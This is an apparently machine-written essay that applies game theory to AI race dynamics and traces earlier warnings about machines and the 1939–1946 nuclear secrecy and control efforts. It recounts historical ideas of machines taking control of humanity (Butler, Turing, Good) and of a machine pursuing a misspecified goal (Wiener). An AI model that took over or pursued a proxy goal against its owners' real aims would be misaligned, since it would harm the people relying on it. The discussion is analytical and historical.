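# Whether AI development is a social dilemma, and what earlier warnings about technology said

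## What a social dilemma is and how to tell whether AI development is one

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting for its own advantage, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if all held back. Air pollution is a familiar example because each driver is better off driving, but everyone breathes the exhaust. Many people now describe AI development this way. A few companies build the most capable AI models and compete to stay ahead of one another, and governments want their own country's companies to win. In this view, all of them would prefer a slower and more careful pace, but a company that slows down alone falls behind, so none slows down.

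In July 2026, 1,171 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to help develop the means to slow automated AI research everywhere at once, because "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In September, Connor Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to see it that way too, since neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

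The prisoner's dilemma has a precise meaning, and it matters whether the AI race fits it. Economists and political scientists use "collective action problem" for a wider range of situations in which groups fail to get what their members want. Some of these problems require enforcement to solve, while others require only trust. There are also races that none of the participants want to stop.

### Dawes's two conditions

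In *Social Dilemmas*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980) defined a social dilemma as a situation in which each individual gets a higher payoff for defecting than for cooperating, no matter what the others do, but all individuals get a higher payoff if all cooperate than if all defect. To cooperate is to hold back for the common good, and to defect is to act for one's own advantage. In an AI race, a company cooperates by developing carefully and defects by taking less care in order to move faster. Dawes gives the example of home heating during an energy shortage. A household that turns down its thermostat shivers and saves the country almost no fuel, but if no household does, the fuel may run out and everyone will freeze.

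In symbols, let N players each choose to cooperate or defect. Write D(m) for what a defector gets when m players cooperate, and C(m) for what a cooperator gets when m players, that one included, cooperate. The two conditions are:

D(m) > C(m + 1), for every m from 0 to N − 1

D(0) < C(N)

The first line compares a player's two options. If m others cooperate, the player can defect and get D(m), or become cooperator number m + 1 and get C(m + 1). If D(m) is greater than C(m + 1) for every m, defecting is a dominant strategy, which means it gives the player the best result whatever the others do. If everyone defects, the result is an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing their choice alone. Dawes calls this equilibrium "deficient" because every player would prefer that everyone cooperate.

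The definition compares each party's payoffs only with that party's other possible payoffs, so applying it doesn't require weighing a company's profit against a citizen's risk. It also requires more than self-interest, since Adam Smith's butcher and baker feed their customers by pursuing their own interests. Dawes attributes the difference between such cases and social dilemmas to externalities, the effects of a person's actions on other people, which are good in the baker's case and bad in a polluter's. Showing that AI companies pursue profit therefore does very little to show that AI development is a social dilemma.

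With two parties, these conditions produce the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two suspects to confess against each other. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use it to set out a view they then argue against, that a state should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals can. They define AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Only the order of the payoffs in their example matters, not the size of the numbers.

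| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for holding back and 2 for racing. A does better by racing either way, and B can reason the same way. So both race and get 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

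### Stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

Game theorists label the four payoffs T, R, P and S, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. T, the temptation, is the payoff for racing while the other player holds back. R, the reward, is what each gets when both hold back, and P, the punishment, is what each gets when both race. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to the player who holds back alone. Which game the players are in depends on how these four payoffs rank.

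| Game | Each party's ranking, best first | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | Enforced penalties or rewards that make racing pay less |
| Stag hunt | R, T, P, S | Verification, so that each can be sure the other is holding back |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | A rule about who gives way, and no irrevocable commitments to go on |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | None between the parties; outsiders must change the payoffs, or evidence must change the ranking |

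In the popular statement of the AI dilemma, as Axios puts it, AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a lab that slows alone risks defeat. This puts R above P and P above S, which is true of both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. It leaves out the comparison between T and R, which separates the first two rows. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is above R, so a company would prefer to race even if it knew for certain that all its rivals were holding back. Martin describes the companies as wanting assurance about their rivals, which is compatible with either game.

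Which game it is may depend on the size of the danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, works this out for two sides that could each build superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds, it loses control of the system with probability q, and both sides then suffer a loss of size D. Otherwise the builder wins W and the other side loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first. The payoffs are then:

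T = (1 − q)W − qD

R = 0

P = −qD

S = −(1 − q)W − qD

Building alone beats mutual restraint only if the risk of doom, q, is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom. If W is 1 and D is 9, the threshold is 10 percent. At a 5 percent risk, building alone is worth 0.5, mutual restraint 0, both building −0.45, and abstaining while the other side builds −1.4. These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20 percent risk, building alone is worth −1, so neither side wants to build if the other abstains. But each would still build if it expected the other to, because both building is worth −1.8 and abstaining alone is worth −2.6. The game is then a stag hunt, and the post concludes that a treaty would need verification and assurance more than punishment.

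This is a real result, but a stag hunt can be nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma. With the same numbers, a side facing a 20 percent risk should hold back if it is at least 44 percent confident that the other will. At an 11 percent risk, just over the threshold, it needs to be 90 percent confident. The threshold also depends on the stakes. Hunter Ash, whose argument the post answers, wrote that the risk must be "well north of 50%" before mutual restraint makes sense, and in the model the threshold is exactly 50 percent when W equals D. One commenter on the post noted that a leader who expects AI to defeat ageing might see a personal prize nearly that large.

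The model also uses the same q whether one side builds or both do, but many people who worry about an AI race fear that competition makes developers careless. Suppose a lone builder runs a 5 percent risk and two rivals in a hurry run a 30 percent risk. Then T is still 0.5 and S is still −1.4, but P drops to −2.7. Each side would now rather let the other build alone than have both build, which makes the game chicken. Each has a reason to convince the other that it won't stop, in the hope that the other will give way. If neither gives way, both get P, the worst outcome.

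Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar revision to their own table. They argue that racing brings several separate catastrophic risks, and that finishing first may not let the winner dominate the loser. They therefore cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. This is true of strict dominance, but on these numbers racing is still never the worse choice. Against a rival who holds back, both choices give 3, and against a rival who races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. Much of their case depends on a further claim, that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

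Deadlock is the possibility people most easily overlook when they call something a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which T is 2.4, P is 2, R is 1 and S is 0.6 in each round, so two reckless developers do better in a round than two careful ones. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, because reckless play builds up a private risk of losing everything. Two players who are always careful end with 59 each, while two who are always reckless end with 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Careful play therefore does better once the risk passes about 13 percent. Developers who believe the risk is lower than that have no common interest in slowing down.

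*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety scenarios in game form, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The payoffs in these scenarios are stipulated, so the labels are hypotheses about actual races.

### Many parties and a shared harm

Most races have more than two competitors. Dawes (1973), in *The Commons Dilemma Game*, described a game for any number of players in which the defector keeps the gain from defecting and everyone shares the harm. In his example, ten players each receive $20 for cooperating. A defector receives an extra $100, but each defection costs the group $120, or $12 per player. Defecting therefore leaves a player $88 better off, whatever the other nine do. If all ten defect, each receives $120 and loses $120, ending up with $0.

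The same structure fits an AI race. Suppose each of n companies gains g by racing, and each racer adds an expected harm h (the size of the harm times its probability) that all n share equally. If m other companies race, a company that joins them gets g − (m + 1)h/n, and one that holds back gets −mh/n. The difference is g − h/n, which doesn't depend on m, so each company does better by racing whenever g is more than h/n. But if all n race, each ends up with g − h, which is a loss whenever g is less than h. The race is therefore a social dilemma when g is between h/n and h.

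If there are five companies, with g = 3 and h = 10, a company that races gains 3 and bears 2 of the harm it causes, so it is 1 better off than if it had not raced. Its four rivals bear the other 8.

| Companies racing | Each racer gets | Each company holding back gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | −3 | −6 |
| 4 | −5 | −8 |
| 5 | −7 | – |

In this table, a company that is holding back gains 1 by joining the race, however many others have already joined. Once all five have joined, each ends at −7, and a company that then stops by itself falls to −8.

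The numbers are only illustrative, but changing them can make the dilemma disappear. If a liability law made each racer bear 4 of its own harm instead of 2, racing would leave it 1 worse off and nobody would race. If g were 12, five racing companies would each end up with 2, which is better than the 0 they get from restraint, and they would be in deadlock.

It also matters who bears the harm. Suppose 8 of every 10 units of harm fall on the public and the five companies share the other 2. If all five race, each company ends with a profit of 1 and the public loses 40. This is a serious externality, but the companies do not face a social dilemma among themselves and have no reason of their own to want a joint slowdown. The case for intervention would then rest on protecting the public, and an agreement the companies drew up for their own benefit would not do that.

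Whether companies race also depends on how many there are. With g and h as before, three companies would each bear 3.3 of the harm they cause and hold back, while four would each bear 2.5 and race. This arithmetic assumes that the harm is divided among the companies, like a cleanup bill. In human extinction, each party would lose everything, however many others there are, but companies have less reason to hold back if they think the danger will be there anyway. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split their resources between speed and safety. In the model, firms race once their number exceeds a critical level, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, in UChicago Harris' *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), is that a catastrophe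 would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

### Four questions, asked at four levels

Whether a particular AI race is a social dilemma comes down to four questions.

1. Does racing pay whatever the others do? The telling case is the one in which all the others hold back. A party that would then hold back too has a problem of trust.
2. Would all the parties prefer general restraint to a general race? Public statements are some evidence of this, and so is what the parties give up to get it. Balance sheets may mislead, because, as Dawes stresses, people also act on conscience and concern for others, and can rank the outcomes differently from the way money would.
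3. Who bears the risk: the racer, its rivals, or people with no part in the decision?
4. Do the parties agree on its size? In the LessWrong model, a side that puts the risk at 5 percent and a side that puts it at 20 percent are playing different games against each other. Evidence about the risk might then do more than a treaty.

The answers can differ depending on which parties one considers. The smallest are the employees within a company or laboratory. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) apply Dawes's idea to individual researchers who can make some sacrifice to follow an ethical norm or ignore it. If too few in a group follow it, everyone in the group risks a loss. They find that cooperation is most likely in small groups where the sacrifice is small and people think the risk of failure is high. Their game is not always a dilemma in Dawes's strict sense, because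 a researcher whose cooperation would bring the group up to the required number can gain by cooperating if the expected loss avoided exceeds the sacrifice.

When people speak of an AI race, most mean a race between companies. Few companies are at the frontier, and each can see much of what the others release. Dawes thought this kind of visibility was important. When two players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's last move, and if they can influence each other's later choices, the dilemma may disappear. He also warned that this influence fades quickly as the number of players grows. It is weakest among the firms and individual users who adopt AI partly because their competitors have. They are numerous and often anonymous to one another, and no single adopter's restraint would change what the rest do.

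States are the last group. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up their investment while acknowledging that AGI could bring a global catastrophe, and models them as rivals who each want to move first. What one group can do also depends on the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed "pacing", or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development, and sorted the steps by who would have to act. Anthropic could admit outside evaluators on its own. Limiting the rate of progress would require the other companies in democratic countries to take part, with help from their governments, and a third step would require authoritarian states as well. Even if a company reached an understanding with every domestic rival, its government could still want to beat China.

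## Warnings about machines, 1863 to 1965

For a century before computer scientists began to worry about a race to build AI, writers and mathematicians warned about machines. They feared that machines would outgrow people, that a machine would pursue a goal its owner had stated badly, and that competition would force people to adopt machines they would have been better off without. Only the third fear describes a social dilemma. A lone inventor with no rivals could face either of the first two problems, and would need foresight or better engineering to avoid them, but not an agreement with anyone else.

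### Machines that outgrow people

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent The Press of Christchurch a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". He described machines as a new kingdom of life, after plants and animals. He suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals. People keep and copy the machines that serve them best, which is how the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century led to the pocket watch. Butler argued that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

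Samuel Butler expected machines to succeed humans as the dominant species but to treat them kindly. People would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, well fed and cared for, because machines would need someone to repair them and help them reproduce. But he also saw more people every day spending their lives tending machines, and he called for the immediate destruction of every machine. He wrote that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection would prove that "the mischief is already done".

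Each step in Butler's story happens because a machine is useful to someone. But he writes of "man" as if humanity were one person with one interest, and one person can gradually become dependent on machines without any conflict with his neighbours. The letter therefore implies a social dilemma at most.

Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, came to a similar conclusion in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He supposed that thinking machines were possible and considered what would follow. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, we should expect them to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In another broadcast that year, he suggested people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments,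 though he thought we should still feel humbled as a species.

Turing did see one conflict of interest. *Irony with a Point*, a study of his views on intelligent machines, notes that he had in mind intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs. That fear gives people a private reason to oppose the machines, whereas in a race private interest pushes people to build them. Turing did not explain why anyone would keep building them if the result was bad for everyone.

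I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines could surpass people in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

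Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early, though people often quote that passage as a warning. If he was right, there was no dilemma, because building quickly was in everyone's interest. His argument does help explain why a race might start. If the first machine can improve itself, its owner may gain a lead that nobody can close, which increases the incentive to race while others hold back. Good did not make that point in 1965, but he came close to it in an autobiographical note of 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013). By then Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and he thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

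### Machines that pursue the wrong goal

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He took Butler's prediction seriously, but his own worry was more practical. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was IBM's checkers-playing program. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews past games and changes the weights to those that would have best fitted the winning games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it.

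Wiener thought this was dangerous partly because machines are fast. Even if people can understand everything a machine does, they may understand it too late, like a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react. Turing's idea of turning off the power works only if someone knows when to do it. Wiener also thought the goal given to a machine could be dangerous. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

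The same could happen in war. Designers could not train a machine for nuclear war on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. They would have to use war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice everything the country cared about, including its survival. Wiener therefore asked people to make sure the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really desired, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

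Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces his main argument that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Newspapers covered the dispute, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 headline reporting that IBM's experts saw no threat of a takeover. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

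Samuel's reply works better against Butler, who wrote about machines as if they were a rival species, than against Wiener. The bottle factory can ruin its owner just by carrying out its instructions, without a will of its own. The ruin comes from what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, which the owner never thought to examine. Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, written long after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) praised one of Wiener's earlier papers as level-headed because Wiener had seen no great harm in computers when he wrote it, and referred to Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

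Even if Wiener was right, his examples are not social dilemmas. The factory owner bankrupts himself and the country with the war machine destroys itself, so each has a selfish reason to check the instructions first, with or without rivals. A dilemma would arise if checking took time and a competitor could win by skipping it. Wiener's war example comes close, since the slower side in a war may lose, but he did not say that rivalry would push either side to hand the decision to a machine. He did reject the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better. His reason was that an individual scientist can see only a small part of a process in which 50 years are like a day, so he was blaming the rush on shortsightedness.

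Wiener knew game theory well enough to have described a race with it, but he doubted that it was much use for war or business. In the theory founded by John von Neumann, who had published his own essay on the dangers of technology in 1955, players prepare for the best move an opponent could make. In Wiener's account, Admiral Nelson won by counting on the inexperience of the continental navies he fought, and would have faced a long and possibly losing conflict if he had assumed that they would make no mistakes. This is a fair caution about payoff tables in general, because rivals' past behavior may be a better guide to what they will do than the move that would be best for them.

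### Competition that compels adoption

Butler had already described this kind of pressure in *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, a traveller finds a country that destroyed its machinery long ago, after a professor wrote a treatise against it. *The Book of the Machines*, the first of three chapters of extracts from the treatise, begins with an argument much like the 1863 letter's. The professor fears how fast machines are changing, rather than any existing machine. He wants people to stop this change "while we can still check it", even if that means destroying advanced machines that are harmless in themselves.

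The next chapter, *The Machines*, explains why people do not stop by themselves. The professor admits that people who use machinery wherever it is profitable do best materially. Machines cannot struggle against each other as animals do, so people struggle for them by encouraging good machines and scrapping bad ones. Anyone who fails to do this "is left behind in the race of competition", and will be uncomfortable and perhaps die. The professor believes this process will end in everyone's subjection. Butler thus says explicitly that each person gains by doing what will harm them all.

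He adds that the way out gets harder with time. The professor reckons that if people lost all their machines and all knowledge of how to make them, they would be extinct in six weeks. Even a sudden end to steam power would be like doubling the population with no extra food. This dependence can turn the dilemma into a deadlock, in which both sides prefer racing to mutual restraint. In the payoff table that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If dependence on machines lowers the payoff from holding back by 1.5, mutual restraint is worth only 1.5 to each side, which is less than the 2 from racing. The danger at the end is the same. If the professor is right about that danger, this is a good reason to act early.

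A social dilemma also requires that the Erewhonians would all prefer a world without machines, which is less clear. In the last of the three chapters, also called *The Machines*, the professor reports what his opponents think. They expect machines to be kind masters, and they say that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing for less money. They add that the change will hardly come in ten thousand years. If most people want what the machines offer, competition is giving them what they want. If the loss falls only on distant descendants, the living are imposing an externality on people who cannot bargain with them, and the living have no selfish reason to agree to stop. The professor says little in reply except that he has nothing in common with people who argue this way, and that the thought of machines superseding his descendants fills him with horror.

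His side still won. He had asked the Erewhonians to end all mechanical progress and destroy every improvement made in the previous 300 years, though he would have preferred 500. They settled on 271, after arguing for several years about whether to spare a kind of mangle, a laundry machine popular with washerwomen. They finally ruled it dangerous, and the 271-year limit was just long enough to include it. Civil wars followed and nearly ruined the country.

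Butler was joking, but any real agreement to give up a technology would raise the same problems of where to draw the line and who would bear the losses. The Erewhonian ban binds everyone, which is the kind of remedy needed in a prisoner's dilemma. Erewhon could destroy its engines more safely than a country with armed neighbours could, because it lies behind mountains and has no industrial rival next door.

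One Erewhonian wrote a serious answer to the professor. He argued that machines are "extra-corporeal limbs". A spade is a longer forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view there is no rival species, and civilisation grew out of people's use of tools. His one serious worry, nearly the opposite of the professor's, was that machines would make people more equal and weaken the competition between them. Yet he also thought that the rich were more highly developed beings than the poor, since they could afford more limbs, such as a special train. So even if machines are only limbs and not future masters, people are still under pressure to adopt them, because those who go without fall behind those who have them.

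It is hard to say which side Butler was on. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, he recalled that soon after his 1863 letter he wrote a second article, which treated machines "from a different point of view" and became the basis for some pages of the novel. He added that this view led him to a theory of life that he still thought quite sound.

In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used the word "technique" for all the methods that people have arrived at by reason and that are the most efficient available, in every field of human activity. Technique includes administration, propaganda and training as well as machinery. Ellul argued that it grows by its own logic, because advances in one field make others possible elsewhere, and solving the problems it creates takes more technique. In his view, once calculation has shown that one method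 is the most efficient, the choice is already made. People may keep to traditional or moral methods, but they will lose to competitors who use the efficient one. If they adopt it they may win, but only by submitting to it.

Ellul therefore stated as plainly as Butler that competition compels adoption. The claim is most convincing where rivals want the same thing and efficiency decides who gets it, as with armies, or firms that sell the same product. It is weaker where people are not competing, as with someone who writes letters by hand for pleasure.

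Critics objected early on that Ellul had left people out of his account of technology. *Confronting the Technological Society* (Matlack, 2014) describes how conference participants responded to an essay in which Ellul argued that technique had become autonomous and was suppressing the conditions for any solution. Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, agreed with much of the essay but complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) later examined the idea that technology is out of control.

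The objection matters because a social dilemma requires people who can choose. If technique advances whatever anyone decides, nobody is cooperating or defecting, and it makes no sense to propose an agreement about it.

People often say they have no choice when they mean that every alternative is worse. A factory owner who must mechanise or go bankrupt may say this, and so may a player in a prisoner's dilemma. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether they would act differently if the payoffs changed. If a tax or a law would lead the owner to keep the old method, he is making a choice, and Ellul's account of competition describes at least half of a social dilemma. If he would mechanise anyway, Ellul's determinism is correct and there is no dilemma to solve. Ellul's examples of competition fit the first case better, since people in them adopt the efficient method to avoid defeat.

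The other condition for a social dilemma, that everyone would prefer general restraint, is harder to find in Ellul. He thought that technique also reshapes people to suit the world it makes, through education, propaganda and entertainment. People who had adapted completely would no longer want to hold back, even if everyone else did too.

In a foreword to the American edition of 1964, Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. He wrote that he was describing what would happen if people gave up their responsibilities, and that freedom consists in overcoming the forces that determine us. This leaves room for people to choose, but they could not rely on a law like Erewhon's ban on machines. In Ellul's account, the modern state is itself a product of technique, and it would need much more technique to enforce such a law.

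## The atomic scientists and the first arms race described as a game, 1939 to 1968

In 1939 a few physicists tried to hold back a dangerous discovery by agreement, with no law or government behind them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting atom split others. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard suggested in 1935 that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also found secrecy in science alien.

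Szilard tried again in January 1939, when news reached New York that uranium atoms could split. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when a colleague, Isidor Rabi, asked how remote, said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

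### The secrecy plan of 1939

By March, Fermi, Szilard and a team in Paris under Frédéric Joliot had each found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists still send their papers to journals, which would record the date of each paper but delay printing it. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts privately. Physicists who kept quiet would not lose credit for their discoveries, so they would have less to gain by defecting.

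The plan nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers, and Fermi gave way to the majority at Columbia. But on April 7 Joliot cabled that he would publish, and on April 22 *Nature* printed his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per split; the true figure is about 2.5. Within weeks, physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research. By then the Columbia group had also given up and published.

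In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account, Smyth attributes Joliot's refusal to one letter that had already been published. Weart, who drew on the French team's papers and recollections, gives more reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His team found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They also feared that if others broke it, they would lose the credit and, with it, perhaps the money for developing nuclear power. These last two worries fit a stag hunt, and a letter from Fermi might have eased them. But the French also thought that copies of unpublished papers would reach Germany and the Soviet Union even if every laboratory kept its word, and that a bomb was many years off. If they were right, they would have gained nothing even if everyone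 had held back, so they did not face a social dilemma that an agreement could solve.

Szilard saw the incentives differently. He argued that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would have to agree to do the same, because Columbia would know his results while he would not know theirs. That is correct if physicists compete for knowledge, but if they compete for credit, it goes to the one who publishes.

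Secrecy did take hold a year later, after war had changed what physicists feared. In June 1940, as German troops pursued the defeated French army, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. He promised authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original date. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, without government involvement. By then Fermi had reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

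The 1940 censorship was easier to achieve than the 1939 plan, partly because a few editors could enforce it. It also had a narrower purpose, as the physicists were now cooperating with their own side to stay ahead of the other.

### A race with one runner

The American and British scientists who built the atomic bomb believed they were racing Germany. In the summer of 1945 a committee of scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory recalled living in "constant apprehension" of German progress until the last day of the European war. Germany had never come close to building a bomb. Its army had concluded that one would not be ready in time to affect the war, and handed the work back to civilian researchers in 1942.

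The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat worked at Los Alamos because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. On that reasoning, he would have preferred that nobody build a bomb, and he worked on one only because he expected Germany to build its own. Late in 1944, James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists there, told him that the Germans had dropped their project. Rotblat asked to leave and went home to Liverpool.

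Hardly anyone else followed Rotblat in leaving the project. He later wrote that some colleagues were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. A game with two players and two choices leaves out these motives. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but by 1944 the scientists had other reasons to continue, and they kept working after learning that Germany had abandoned its own effort.

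### Plans for international control

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by a Chicago committee that was led by the physicist James Franck and included Szilard, predicted that without an international agreement the next arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even. The estimate of three or four years was good, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but the SoviUnion did not draw even until the 1970s.

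The committee thought that a larger arsenal would not make the United States safe, because a weaker enemy that feared being outgunned might launch a surprise attack. Every great power had reason to fear such an attack, so the committee believed that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way of a treaty. In the terms of game theory, which few people knew then, it was claiming that the powers were in a stag hunt. The committee therefore opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, because nobody would trust a country that had done so when it later proposed a ban. It suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead. It also argued that if agreement was hopeless, the United States should delay revealing the bomb for as long as it could, to extend its lead.

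The committee added that a paper agreement would not be enough, because no nation could stake its existence on another's signature. In January 1946, five consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, took up the problem of enforcement. Their March report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the officials who led the work. The consultants began by looking for a way to make inspection work, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone could not work.

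Their main reason was that making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs involve much of the same work. If nations ran their own plants and promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to detect a change of purpose. One plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and would understand the work less well than the plant's operators. Each nation's suspicion that another was cheating would also give it a strong incentive to cheat first.

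The consultants therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. A dangerous plant run by anyone else would be a warning, so inspectors would not need to guess its purpose. The Authority would spread its own plants among countries so that no nation would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said punishment was "at the very heart" of the matter and insisted that no great power should be able to veto it. Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later with a plan of his own. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the three proposals.

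| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Authority owns all uranium and dangerous plants | Authority controls dangerous plants; private firms may mine and refine | Nations keep their own |
| Inspection | Authority inspects the safe plants that nations run | Same, beginning with a survey of each nation's ores | A committee under the Security Council |
| Sanctions | No automatic penalty; early warning gives others time to act | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each nation's own laws; veto stays |
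| US bombs | Washington decides when to stop making them | Disposed of once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits before the United States gave up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could still withdraw. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone knew whether the controls worked. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the United States would not give up its deterrent while it was sending its soldiers home and Soviet troops were in Europe.

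The dispute over the veto mattered less than either side claimed. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out at the time that if a nation broke the treaty, the others could act against it whatever the Security Council did, and that the final sanction was war in any case. On December 31, 1946, ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

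Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his cables, shows that in November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection, but adds that this doesn't mean he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one. The first claim suggests that arming was Stalin's dominant strategy, and the second that he armed because he expected the Americans to. Nobody ever offered him an agreement that would have shown which was right. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail.

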